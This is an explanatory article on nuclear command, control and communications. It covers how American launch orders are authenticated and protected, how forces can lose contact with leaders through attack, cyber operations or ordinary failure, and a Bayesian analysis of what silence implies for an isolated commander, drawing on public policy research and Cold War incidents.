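# Loss of Communications and Delegated Nuclear Launch Authority

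## How a nuclear launch order is given and protected

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications links that a country's leaders use to learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. In the United States, only the president may order the use of a nuclear weapon, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. An enemy who killed the president, or cut the president off from the forces, might therefore escape retaliation. Since the 1950s, governments have looked for ways to prevent this, including giving lower commanders advance permission to fire and building partly automatic systems to send the order.

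Both remedies change a procedure that normally runs from sensors to the leader and then to the launch crews. More is publicly known about the American version than any other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it uses 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

### One order, step by step

*All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes what would happen if Russia launched land-based missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would process the data and send it to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; to Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. About ten minutes after launch,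 radars in places like Greenland and Alaska could pick up the missiles in mid-flight.

The radars work on a different physical principle from the satellites, so one kind of fault is less likely to produce false readings from both. Officers combine the two sources into an attack assessment, a judgement about whether an attack is under way and, if so, who is attacking and the type and scale of the attack. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, this is partly a human judgement, since the NORAD commander has to decide whether the sensor data are valid and staff confirm the automated displays by voice with the sensor sites. This first step therefore needs fast data links from the satellites and remote radar stations, and a working voice line to the sensor sites.

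If the officers are confident enough, the Pentagon command centre contacts the White House Military Office, which connects the president to a secure channel. The president might be in the bunker under the White House, on an aircraft or in a motorcade. The president then joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, if they can be found. The conference needs a two-way voice link between people who may be scattered across the country. The advisers are useful, but the president does not have to consult anyone.

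When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the senior duty officer at the Pentagon centre opens a more formal decision conference. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. The president can choose one of these plans, ask for another if time allows, or wait. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card, the "biscuit", which proves the speaker's identity. The card does not unlock any weapon, although people often say that the president carries "the nuclear codes". This step requires a two-way link to a command centre that can check the code.

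The command centre then turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message of reportedly about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes to authenticate the order and codes to unlock the weapons. Staff can send it within a minute. In *Crimson Tide*, a Naval Submarine League article about the film of the same name, retired submarine captain Mel Lyman explains why the message is so short. The president might have time to approve only one message, so a single text had to direct every kind of force and still be as short as possible. The communications link that carries it can be one-way, but it has to reach silos, bombers and submerged submarines.

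The crews open a safe and compare the message with a sealed card that they already hold, so they can confirm that an order is genuine without a reply from Washington. A crew that has received nothing can't use this check to find out whether anyone tried to send an order.

Five crews of two officers oversee each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, the American land-based type. The crews turn their keys together at the set time, but two crews can fire the missiles even if the other three refuse. Knight-Boyle gives a minimum of two minutes from order to launch for these missiles and about fifteen for those on submarines, after which nobody can recall them.

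Several backups protect this chain. An E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, stands ready to take off within minutes and serve as a flying command centre. The smaller E-6B relays orders to submarines, silos and bombers, and can launch Minuteman missiles if their underground control centres are out of action. The Department of Defense calls the hardened core of the network the "thin-line". It connects the president, the main advisers and designated commanders, and must keep working through any attack.

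### Launch under attack and riding out

A missile launched from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take half that. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that detection, assessment and transmission would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

The limit applies to launch under attack, which means launching after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. The alternative is to ride out the attack and then decide. Launch under attack uses the command system while it is still intact, but the president must act on sensor readings alone, and those have been wrong. War on the Rocks describes two Cold War false alarms: a misplaced training tape produced a report of 200 Soviet missiles, and a failed 46-cent computer chip produced a report of 220.

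Riding out an attack before retaliating removes the risk of launching on a false alarm, such as a training tape mistaken for a real strike. It also lets the side under attack find out how large the strike was. But the launch procedure must then work after the attack. A president or successor must be alive, must learn what has happened, and must have a working link to forces that can still fire. Submarines at sea are the most likely to be able to fire. They gain little from a hurried launch because the incoming missiles aren't aimed at them, but an order must still be able to reach them hours later.

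The central question is therefore how reliable the links are. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System*, recalls the Cold War worry that military advisers would press a president to launch under attack, arguing that no one could be sure the command system would work afterwards. Davis, a former Pentagon official, adds that the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s found that the United States could still retaliate devastatingly after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps less coherently. He would plan on a delay of many hours and keep launch under attack only as an option for times of extreme alert.

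Other analysts, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, see nothing inherently dangerous in keeping the option of a prompt launch, because a president is always free to wait. In practice, a president who doubts that the chain of command will exist in half an hour has little freedom to wait, so the argument depends on how likely leaders and their communications links are to survive an attack.

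### The always/never dilemma

NC3 must ensure that the forces will carry out an authorised launch order (positive control) and that they will launch nothing without one (negative control). These two requirements are in tension, and the political scientist Peter Feaver called the combination the "always/never dilemma". His colleague Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, thought it amounted to asking the military to do the impossible.

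In 1958 the US Air Force chief of staff described a "fail safe" scheme under which the alert force could take off but would continue to its targets only on a specific instruction, as Berghofer (2025) recounts in *Guarding the unthinkable*. The rule protects against a war begun by mistake, but it also gives an enemy a good reason to block communications, because a force that receives no instruction will not attack.

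The locks on Trident missile submarines illustrate this tradeoff more precisely. Until October 1997, an American submarine crew had everything on board that it physically needed to fire. It was under orders to fire only on an authenticated message, and the Navy argued that a coded lock would be redundant because a launch required so many people to cooperate. Jerry Miller, writing for the Naval Submarine League in the late 1980s, warned that if locks made the missiles much less reliable, they would also weaken deterrence. In the early 1990s, a federal commission nevertheless recommended that a launch require something from outside the submarine. The Navy moved the captain's launch key into a new safe, and the crew has to derive the combination from a value in the launch message.

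Lyman reports that the commission did not believe a rogue crew was a real danger. Its members accepted slightly less readiness because the Cold War was over. The designers also limited the loss of readiness. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and opening either one opens the safe. The crew works out the combination while making its other preparations. Lyman also sees a benefit, since the safe opening is a second, independent sign that the order is real and may spare the crew some doubt.

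However, no design could remove the submarine's new dependence on communications. Before the change, a submarine that had lost all communications could still physically launch its missiles. Now it must receive a message first, so anyone who blocks that message prevents the launch.

Governments strike this balance differently. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely. On the other side, Vipin Narang writes in the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* that many states can't afford hardened, redundant links like the American ones, and some can't accept a force that would "fail impotent" in the worst case. Both can be right, because a country with poor links has the strongest motive to loosen negative control and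 may also be the least able to correct a subordinate's mistake.

### Authority and ability

The Trident case also shows the difference between authority to launch, which is permission under the state's own rules, and ability to launch, which is possession of the weapon, the crew, the keys, the codes and anything else physically necessary. The phrase "launch authority" often blurs the two. A Trident captain in 1990 had the ability without the authority. A captain today who carried a signed letter from the president permitting a launch if Washington is destroyed would have the authority but no means of opening the safe. Even the president has authority without direct ability, because other people send the codes and turn the keys.

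Coded locks began as a way to separate possession of a nuclear weapon from the ability to use it. Admiral Holland, in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, traces them to American nuclear weapons aboard the aircraft of European allies. The allied pilots had the aircraft and the bombs, but an American unit on the base would supply the number that unlocked the bombs only after authorisation. The Air Force later put the same kind of lock on Minuteman missiles, when it cut launch crews to two people from the four used for the older Titan missile.

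A permissive action link prevents arming or launching a weapon until someone enters the right code. Submarines have a lock on one vital component of the launch system instead of on each weapon, but the effect is similar. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, crews of land-based missiles, submarines and strategic bombers all now need a code from outside the crew.

For submarines, separate organisations create the authentication codes and the unlocking codes and distribute them by separate routes. Lyman writes that the two come together only at the top levels of command. It seems, then, that the staff of a surviving command post could have the codes the crews need without having the right to send them. A government that wants a subordinate to be able to retaliate must hand over both the permission and the codes, which it can do at different times. Narang defines delegation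 as giving up the ability to use the weapons, regardless of who has formal authority. He argues that every nuclear state does this at some point, in peacetime or as a conflict unfolds. By that definition, an official statement that only the leader may order a launch does not rule out delegation.

### Losing the leader, the information or the link

Decapitation is an attack meant to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting them off from their forces. A remedy for one of these may not help with the other.

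The leader may be dead, unconscious or unable to prove who they are. When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, the president was separated from his military aide, and hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card in them. The FBI later found the card in a hospital bin. For a time, Reagan was alive but could not have authenticated an order in the normal way. When a leader dies, the whole office usually passes to the next person in line. This settles the legal question immediately, but the successor still has to learn of it, find a secure channel and prove their identity to a command centre.

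A leader may also survive an attack and still be able to reach the forces, but lose the information needed to decide. If the satellites and radars are gone, the president could send a valid order without knowing who had attacked, or how heavily. Davis writes that a decision to retaliate should be legitimate, rational and well informed, and that most of the work on NC3 has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides. Adding transmitters would only make a badly informed order more likely to get through.

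Finally, the leader may be alive, informed and decided, but the order may fail to arrive. Backup transmitters exist for this case. The United States once had a missile that would broadcast launch codes if leaders could not transmit them. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) dates this missile to 1961. A broken link may also recover. The Department of Defense expects nuclear effects to disrupt some of its systems for minutes to hours, which is a long time for a president considering launch under attack but tolerable for a country that has chosen to ride out the attack.

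A submarine crew that stops receiving messages cannot tell from the silence whether the president is dead or a transmitter has broken. In either case no code arrives, and under the present American rules the missiles are not launched without one. This protects against an officer who would fire wrongly. It also leaves the isolated commander, an officer in charge of nuclear weapons who has lost contact with higher authority, with little to do except wait and try to restore contact, even if the country has been destroyed and the missiles are intact. Davis writes that retaliation can be authorised either by leaders who survive long enough to order it or by leaders who delegated the authority beforehand. A state that cannot count on its leaders surviving that long must settle before any attack who may decide whether to retaliate if the order cannot come.

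## How forces can lose contact with their leaders

A unit has lost contact when it can neither receive orders from higher authority nor confirm that higher authority still exists. The cause could be a nuclear explosion over the capital or a worn-out part in a transmitter. According to Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, the American command system must detect an attack, connect the president with advisers, send the order and keep control of the forces that survive. Most causes of lost contact damage only some of these functions. Analysts have mostly described the damage itself, so any account of what a cut-off crew would notice is partly inferred from how the links work.

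### A nuclear strike on the capital and command posts

A few warheads on Washington could kill the president and several successors and destroy the Pentagon command centre within minutes. Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, recalls that many Cold War studies by Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, began with a Soviet salvo against Washington. They also assumed explosions high above Nebraska that would knock out power and telephone networks. Planners expected a "ragged" American response, less devastating than one from an undamaged force. By the 1980s, Bracken writes, communications were clearly the weak link, and buying more weapons would add little if an attack could paralyse retaliation.

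A nuclear explosion would destroy a headquarters within half an hour of launch. Nobody could rebuild it during the war, but control could pass to an aircraft or an alternate site once officials had found a successor. Communication links would fail at different times. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, cites a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, that connectivity under nuclear attack changes over time. Explosions disturb the atmosphere and block radio signals, relay aircraft fly in and out of line of sight, batteries fail and generators run out of fuel. Some links would also recover, but Carter saw no way to estimate the odds.

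A missile crew in Montana would probably lose several links in quick succession, after warning messages had already raised the alert. It might later hear from an airborne command post. A submerged submarine crew would have less information. The radio broadcast it receives would stop, or would continue from a transmitter whose operators had also lost contact with Washington.

### Conventional strikes on shared systems

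Nuclear and conventional forces increasingly use the same satellites, radars and networks, which analysts call entanglement. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, for example, carry messages for both kinds of American forces, according to *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026), a former under secretary of defence's study of threats to American NC3. An enemy that wanted only to stop the United States from coordinating its ships and aircraft would have good reason to attack these satellites.

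James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026), argues that both sides in a war between the United States and either China or Russia could have strong incentives to attack such shared systems. Over the course of a conventional war, the nuclear command system of one or both sides could become severely degraded without anyone intending it.

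This kind of loss would probably build up over days or weeks. Engineers could reroute traffic or repair a ground station, but they couldn't quickly replace a satellite. The isolated crew would know that a conventional war was under way and would see some links fail while others still worked.

Bracken wants governments to distinguish attacks meant to disrupt communications from attacks that disrupt them incidentally, and to weigh the incidental damage as they weigh harm to civilians. He fears that civilian leaders might approve a "conventional" attack without understanding its nuclear consequences. The distinction would help the attacker plan, but the side that loses a satellite can't see what the attacker intended, and it may already have threatened a severe response to such an attack. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, criticised the first Trump administration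 for threatening to consider nuclear use if an adversary attacked American command and control. Under that 2018 policy, an attack on a shared satellite could have met the condition even if the attacker was fighting a purely conventional war.

### Satellites and electromagnetic pulse

If the infrared warning satellites failed, officers at NORAD would have to rely on radar. They would learn of a launch several minutes later and have no second source to check it against. If the communications satellites failed, the president could still know of the attack but would have fewer ways to hold a conference or send an order.

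An attacker can jam a satellite link, damage the satellite's sensors or destroy the satellite. A jammed link returns when the jamming stops, but a destroyed satellite has to be replaced. Edelman reports that China regularly uses jammers in military exercises and may be developing ways to interfere with the protected frequencies the American military uses. China also has ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellite sensors.

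One response is to use many more satellites. *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) opens with General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400. Using more satellites would help against weapons that destroy one at a time, but it would help less against a nuclear explosion in space, which can damage many at once. American and Soviet tests during the Cold War demonstrated this danger, and Edelman writes that Russia appears to be developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon.

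A nuclear explosion at high altitude also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that almost instantly induces strong currents in cables and electronics over a wide area. Operators may be able to restart some equipment within minutes or hours, but burnt-out parts need replacing. Carter thought that estimates of these currents and of the disturbed atmosphere relied on so many assumptions that no single probability of keeping contact would mean much.

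After an attack on satellites alone, a crew on land would lose its satellite link, but its cables and ground radio would still work. After an electromagnetic pulse, mains power and several pieces of equipment might fail at the same instant, with no blast nearby. A submarine crew would notice only that it had stopped receiving transmissions.

*NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, proposes that the major powers pledge not to target satellites used for nuclear command. The pledge would demand little in peacetime, but in a war it would require each side to spare satellites that also direct the other's conventional forces. This overlap, known as entanglement, makes the pledge harder to keep.

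### Cyber-attack

A cyber-attack can stop messages, as jamming does. It can also remain hidden until the attacker uses it, or alter information while the link continues to work, and in either case the side under attack may not know it has a problem.

Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains why the secrecy of network intrusions matters. A country has to reveal its nuclear weapons for them to deter anyone, but an intruder in a computer network has to stay hidden, because a defender who learns of the intrusion can repair or reconfigure the network. An attacker therefore can't easily use the intrusion as a threat. If one state has secretly disabled another's launch communications, the victim may stand firm in a crisis because it believes it can retaliate, while the attacker presses harder because it believes the victim can't. Both are acting sensibly on what they know,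 but war is more likely than if both knew the truth.

Lindsay notes that defenders can often reverse the damage from a cyber-attack once they discover it. Schneider makes a similar point about attacks on a command facility's power supply or cooling, since the facility should have generators or manual backups. An attacker relying on such an intrusion would have only a short time to exploit it.

Altered information is harder to deal with than a silent link because the crew may not realize it needs to try another link. It may keep relying on the false data, and after discovering the fault, it may doubt the backup too. The launch crews' sealed cards should expose a forged order, but they don't protect the sensor data officers use to assess an attack. Schneider warns that even small manipulations could lead operators to distrust all data entering the system, especially when they don't understand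 the algorithms that process it.

Neither Schneider nor Lindsay thinks such attacks are easy. Lindsay writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated", and that almost every operation needs custom engineering for its target. States have still looked for ways to carry them out. During the Cold War, an American programme called Canopy Wing combined electronic warfare and information operations to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces, though the programme is not evidence that such attacks succeeded. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage and were badly frightened.

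New equipment lowers the risk of losing contact in some ways and raises it in others. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) says that moving from analogue to digital systems makes them faster and more resilient but also creates new vulnerabilities in cyberspace, space and the electronic domain. Some of the old equipment was hard to attack through a network partly because of its age. The main system for sending launch messages across the American arsenal used 1970s-style floppy disks until about 2019.

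A crew cut off by a cyber-attack might see what looks like an ordinary software fault, or apparently normal traffic, and not realise that anything was missing.

### Ordinary failure

Communications links can also fail without enemy action. Edelman thinks age may be the greatest strain on American NC3, because many systems are long past their planned service lives and some parts are hard to obtain. Decades of consolidating equipment to save money have also left fewer spares. In 2019, two of the Navy's E-6B relay aircraft had separate serious accidents, one involving a bird strike. The Navy has so few of these aircraft that even a minor accident can remove a noticeable part of the backup system.

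An ordinary fault usually disables one link, and technicians can repair it or switch to another. The crew would see a single failure with no earlier rise in alert level. In a common-cause failure, however, one fault or intrusion disables several supposedly independent links at once. This could happen if many radios used the same defective chip, or if a shared power supply failed. The crew would then see several links fail together, much as they might in an attack.

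Total loss of contact seems to be very rare in peacetime. General John Hyten told Congress in March 2019 that he had never lost connectivity with the nuclear force in his 27 months as head of Strategic Command. He said he could not effectively explain why the system worked so well, since its builders had assembled it through different pathways and structures about fifty years earlier. His record is weak evidence of how the system would perform under attack. Bracken points out that even the small, non-nuclear attacks of 11 September 2001 left the president out of touch with the forces for a time.

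### Network structure and escalation

Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that the danger from a cyber-attack depends on the structure of the network attacked. She distinguishes deliberate nuclear use, which a state chooses as part of its strategy; inadvertent use, which results from a conventional war that neither side meant to turn nuclear; and accidental use, in which no state decides to use nuclear weapons. Her hypotheses about which networks favour which kind of use are as follows.

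| | Few large hubs with few routes between them | Many small hubs with many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional systems shared** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| **Nuclear and conventional systems separate** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient to cyber-attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Centralised hubs encourage deliberate escalation because an attacker can expect one successful attack to disable much of the network for a long time. If the nuclear network is also separate from the conventional one, the attacker knows exactly what it is hitting, and that confidence could tempt a state to strike first.

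Entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, makes an attacker less certain what a strike will disable. A state may attack what it takes to be a conventional hub and disable part of its enemy's nuclear command, and the enemy may see this as preparation for a nuclear strike. Spreading the shared functions across many small hubs makes each a less attractive target, but the added complexity makes faults harder to understand and accidents more likely.

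American NC3 contains more than one of these structures. Its sensors are now numerous and varied, so losing a few does little harm, but their data pass through a small number of processing centres. The command posts are few by design, because limiting the places that can issue an order helps prevent unauthorised orders. Schneider regards them as the hardest targets for a cyber-attack and the most dangerous to lose. Cables are the most secure links, but they work only where commanders can reach a physical connection. Satellite links are easier to disrupt than moving radio relays because their ground stations stay in one place.

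She considers attacks on trust more likely and more dangerous than attacks that shut down a command post. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may put its forces on alert and give lower commanders launch authority in advance, which makes a mistake more dangerous if false data then reach those forces. An operator under great stress would have to decide whether the errors are the start of an attack.

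This is an argument from network theory, and no known attack on a nuclear command system has tested it. Some of the evidence Schneider reviews also weighs against it. Studies of real cyber incidents, wargames and survey experiments have found little link between cyber operations and escalation, although wargame research also suggests that a cyber advantage can make players overconfident. She writes that people have so far tended to be overly cautious about nuclear false alarms. An operator who distrusts the data could either wait or panic, and the theory does not establish which is more likely. Her account of how fear of disruption leads to riskier alert postures is more persuasive, because it requires only that leaders believe their network is vulnerable.

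### Backups and their modernisation

The United States relies on different kinds of backup because no single kind would survive everything that could cut off contact. It has fixed alternate sites for the Pentagon command centre, but Edelman writes that adversaries know where they are and would probably destroy them in a decapitating strike. He therefore considers aircraft more important, since an enemy can't target them in advance once they are flying. But there are few of them, and they eventually need fuel, maintenance and a place to land.

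Submarines are hard to reach because seawater blocks most radio signals. Very-low-frequency signals penetrate far enough for a submerged submarine to receive them, but they carry information slowly, which is another reason to keep launch messages short. The shore stations that transmit at these frequencies need enormous antennas and are obvious targets. The E-6B aircraft can also transmit at these frequencies by trailing a long wire in flight, so an order can still reach submarines after the shore stations are destroyed.

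Most of these systems are due for replacement, but few of the replacements are ready. As of early 2026, according to Edelman:

- The Air Force had awarded a contract for a successor to the E-4B flying command centre, with no date for its first operational use.
- The Navy was extending the life of the E-6B, which entered service in 1989, until 2038, while studying a successor based on the C-130J transport aircraft.
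- New communications satellites were due to begin operating by 2032. The Atlantic Council expects them first to supplement the present ones and then to replace them during the 2030s.
- The Space Force was developing new infrared warning satellites, and the Pentagon planned to digitise older warning radars.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that NC3 modernisation will cost $154 billion over ten years, though Edelman calls this figure debatable. Modernisation is also difficult because, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, responsibility for buying the equipment is fragmented.

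In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) called for the United States to give up launching on warning and to build a command system robust enough to direct retaliation after an attack.

### What the public knows about testing

A Strategic Command instruction from June 2020, which Hayes's Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom of information request, describes in unusual detail how the military tests these links. Under the instruction, a test flight should, where feasible, begin with a practice launch message and continue through weapon release. The Air Force also simulates a Minuteman launch twice a year, with crews turning their keys without firing a missile. It conducts a real test launch each year using the airborne control system.

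Other exercises check the radio connection between the aircraft and the missile fields. A connection rate of 99% over 12 months counts as fully satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable. The results for deployed systems, the required number of tests, and the required statistical confidence are secret.

The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and carry out every necessary step. Planners do not include this probability when they calculate whether a weapon will reach its target. Hayes uses invented numbers to show the effect of leaving it out. If a missile has a 0.90 chance of working and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving and acting on the order, the combined chance is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765.

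Combining the two numbers would not solve the larger problem. Following Carter, Hayes argues that procedures would change abruptly in a nuclear war and operators would try to improvise. Testing this improvisation realistically in peacetime would undermine the strict authentication that prevents an unauthorised launch. A 99% score therefore shows that a link works on ordinary days, but is a poor guide to whether it would work after an attack. Hayes also suggests that such figures could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons, but the instruction contains no evidence that they have influenced any president.

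### How a limited strike could loosen control

A small nuclear exchange could weaken American command even if every headquarters survived. In *Right of Launch*, Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) imagine that Russia uses a few low-yield weapons in a European war and the president orders a limited response just before leaving the White House. They are concerned that this order could weaken control over the remaining American weapons.

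For a strictly limited strike, launch crews receive a code that unlocks only the chosen missiles. But a missile might fail, a new target might appear, or communications might break down while the president is in a helicopter. To prepare for this, the president could authorise further strikes in advance, or send all launch crews and command posts a universal code that unlocks every land-based and submarine missile.

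Once crews had the unlock codes, a submarine crew that lost contact could fire without another message, and any two crews in a Minuteman squadron could launch its missiles. The crews would still lack authority for strikes the president had not ordered, but the locks would no longer prevent such strikes. Restoring the locks would be slow because technicians have to deliver new codes and equipment to each base and submarine. This often takes a full day at a missile base and could take days or weeks for a submarine that first has to return to port.

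The extreme case depends on the president choosing to release the universal code, and Blair and colleagues do not suggest that officers want to start a war. The president could send only the limited code and accept the risk of being unable to order a second strike. But fear of losing contact gives the president a reason to release more codes at a time when a mistaken launch could turn a limited war into a general one. Blair and colleagues conclude that the United States should rely less on limited nuclear strikes.

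### The renewed fear of decapitation

Edelman argues that Russian and Chinese weapons have revived a danger that last seriously worried American officials in the early 1980s. In 2021, China tested a system that circled the globe and released a hypersonic glide vehicle, which missed its target. Such a weapon could in theory approach the United States from the south and avoid much of its early warning system, although the rocket would still give off heat at launch. Russia has shown an animation of its Sarmat missile flying over the South Pole, but the missile has had test failures and delays.

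Russia and China have both tested weapons against satellites. Russia destroyed one of its own in November 2021, and in April 2024 it vetoed a United Nations resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in space. Edelman says that Russia has deep command bunkers in the Urals and that China appears to be building a very large one near Beijing. He also fears that the two countries might coordinate an attack.

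On this evidence, both countries can threaten parts of American NC3 or are trying to develop the means, but as Edelman says, that does not establish that either plans a decapitating strike. Many of the weapons have other uses. Anti-satellite weapons would be valuable in a conventional war, and Russia designed one of its hypersonic weapons to get past American missile defences. A bunker may show only that a government fears an attack on its own leaders.

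Preventing retaliation would also be much harder than damaging the command system. An attacker would have to find the president's successors, disable the airborne command posts and cut every communication link to the submarines, with little chance to test the plan beforehand. Bracken thinks the United States could very probably still retaliate. Edelman himself cites a 2025 article by Acton, who is much less alarmed by the threat and considers it manageable.

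Edelman's case therefore rests mainly on the consequences of a decapitating strike. He accepts that such a strike may be unlikely, but thinks it is probably the only imaginable way to win a nuclear war decisively, and so worth guarding against. He wants senior officials to learn and rehearse the plans for keeping the government running. He also wants the United States to publicise these exercises so that Russia and China doubt that a decapitating strike would succeed.

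## What loss of contact does and does not show

An isolated commander can't tell from silence alone what caused it, so the commander has to weigh the possible explanations. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a method for doing this.

### The calculation

The chance that an attack caused the silence depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, how reliably an attack would cut contact, and how often contact fails for other reasons. To find it, multiply the first two, then divide by the total probability of losing contact from any cause. With A for a nuclear attack and S for silence, the rule is:

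P(A | S) = P(S | A) × P(A) / [P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not A) × P(not A)]

The vertical bar means "given", and P(A), the probability before the evidence arrives, is the prior.

All the numbers that follow are invented, because nobody has the data for real ones. Suppose that in a given hour of a tense week an attack has a prior of 0.001, that an attack would cut contact with probability 0.9, and that contact fails without an attack with probability 0.001. Then:

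P(A | S) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.000999) ≈ 0.47

In a million such hours, an attack would come in 1,000 and cut contact in 900 of those. In the other 999,000 hours, contact would fail 999 times. An officer who loses contact is therefore in one of 1,899 hours, 900 of which contain an attack, so the chance of an attack is 47%. The officer could easily confuse this with the 90% chance that an attack would cut contact, and wrongly conclude that silence very probably means an attack.

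| Invented situation | Prior chance of attack | Chance of failure without attack | Chance of attack given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension, reliable links | 0.001 | 0.001 | 47% |
| Tension, less reliable links | 0.001 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Calm, reliable links | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.09% |
| Crisis that raises only the prior | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90% |
| Crisis that raises both | 0.01 | 0.01 | 48% |

If harmless failures are ten times as common, the chance of an attack falls from 47% to 8%, although the officer has seen the same thing. The commander therefore needs to know how often the equipment fails under present conditions, not in last year's tests. It also follows that a state that modernises its links will lose contact less often, but its officers will have more reason to suspect an attack when they do.

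The result depends heavily on the prior. In the calm case, where the prior is one in a million, there are about 1,100 harmless failures for every attack that cuts contact, even with the reliable links. General Hyten's record of 27 months, or about 19,700 hours, without losing connectivity provides a rough check. A common statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at three divided by the number of hours, or about 0.00015 an hour. With that rate and the calm prior, the chance of an attack given silence is still about 0.6%. However, Hyten was speaking of his own contact with the force, and a single submarine crew may lose contact much more often.

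The length of the silence matters too. Suppose technicians repair nine harmless faults in ten within an hour, while the damage from an attack lasts. If the line is still dead after an hour, the chance of an attack in the first example rises from 47% to about 90%. Waiting is therefore informative, since contact may return and settle the matter, and harmless explanations become less likely if it doesn't. How much less likely depends on how rare long faults are, which operators may not know for a network under stress.

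Even a commander who was certain that an attack had occurred would not know who had attacked, how heavy the attack was, whether the leader was alive, or whether a living leader had decided to hold fire.

### What a crisis changes

A crisis makes both an attack and a harmless communications failure more likely. If only the chance of attack rose, silence would be much stronger grounds for alarm, as in the 90% row of the table. But harmless failures also increase because submarines go deeper to hide and miss broadcasts, relay aircraft fly more hours with less maintenance, message traffic rises, and staff connect equipment that they have never used together. If the prior probability of attack and the failure rate both rise tenfold, the probability that silence means an attack barely changes.

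During the Cuban missile crisis, an emergency radar network produced a false report of an attack on Florida. Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, summarises Scott Sagan's account of the incident. The United States had built the network in a hurry to watch Cuba, which made a false report more likely. On 28 October 1962, a software test at a radar in New Jersey simulated a missile launch from Cuba just as a Soviet satellite came into view, and operators reported an attack. The other radars that should have checked the report were not working, and nobody had told the operators to expect the satellite. The alarm ended when the predicted time of impact passed without a detonation.

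An officer may well notice that a crisis makes war more likely but miss that it also makes communications more likely to fail. Every briefing covers the danger of war, while the extra strain on a relay station is visible mainly to the people who maintain it. An officer who raises the prior probability of war but keeps the peacetime failure rate would put the probability of an attack at 90% when the better estimate was 48%.

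### A third explanation

The calculation so far treats every cause of lost contact other than a nuclear attack as harmless. But in a war between nuclear states, an enemy might cut the links without using a nuclear weapon, by a cyber-attack or by striking a satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces.

Suppose that in the same tense hour a non-nuclear cyber-attack on the links has a prior probability of 0.01 and would cut contact half the time. The joint probabilities with silence are now 0.0009 for a nuclear attack, 0.005 for a cyber-attack and 0.00099 for an ordinary fault. Dividing each by their sum gives about 13% for a nuclear attack, 73% for a cyber-attack and 14% for a fault.

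A commander who asks only whether the silence came from an attack or an accident would correctly put the chance of an attack at 86%. But most of that is the chance of a cyber-attack. The chance of a nuclear attack, the only kind that permission to retaliate for a nuclear attack covers, is 13%. Proving that the silence was hostile would rule out a fault but still leave a cyber-attack more than five times as likely as a nuclear one. These figures depend on the invented prior for cyber-attack, which is perhaps the hardest of these numbers to estimate because successful intrusions stay secret.

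### November 1961 and common-cause failure

On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command in Omaha simultaneously lost its lines to NORAD in Colorado and the warning data from the missile-detection radar at Thule in Greenland. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes the routes, which included commercial telephone circuits, as "ostensibly independent". If they had been independent, they would have been very unlikely to all fail at once by chance, and an attack on the radar and the command post would have been the natural explanation.

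The command also had some reason to fear sabotage. Chiles (2014) notes in *DEFCON Diaries* that six months earlier a small radical group had dynamited three microwave towers in the American West, interrupting the command's alert network. Most analysts at the time expected a Soviet first strike to begin with sabotage. Chiles suggests the bombing may have added to the alarm in November.

Strategic Air Command alerted its bases, and B-52 crews started their engines with instructions not to take off without further orders, according to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war*. The command could still use radio and reached a B-52 already flying near Thule, whose crew contacted the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place. The alert posture gave the commanders time to check because bombers, unlike missiles in flight, can wait with their engines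 running.

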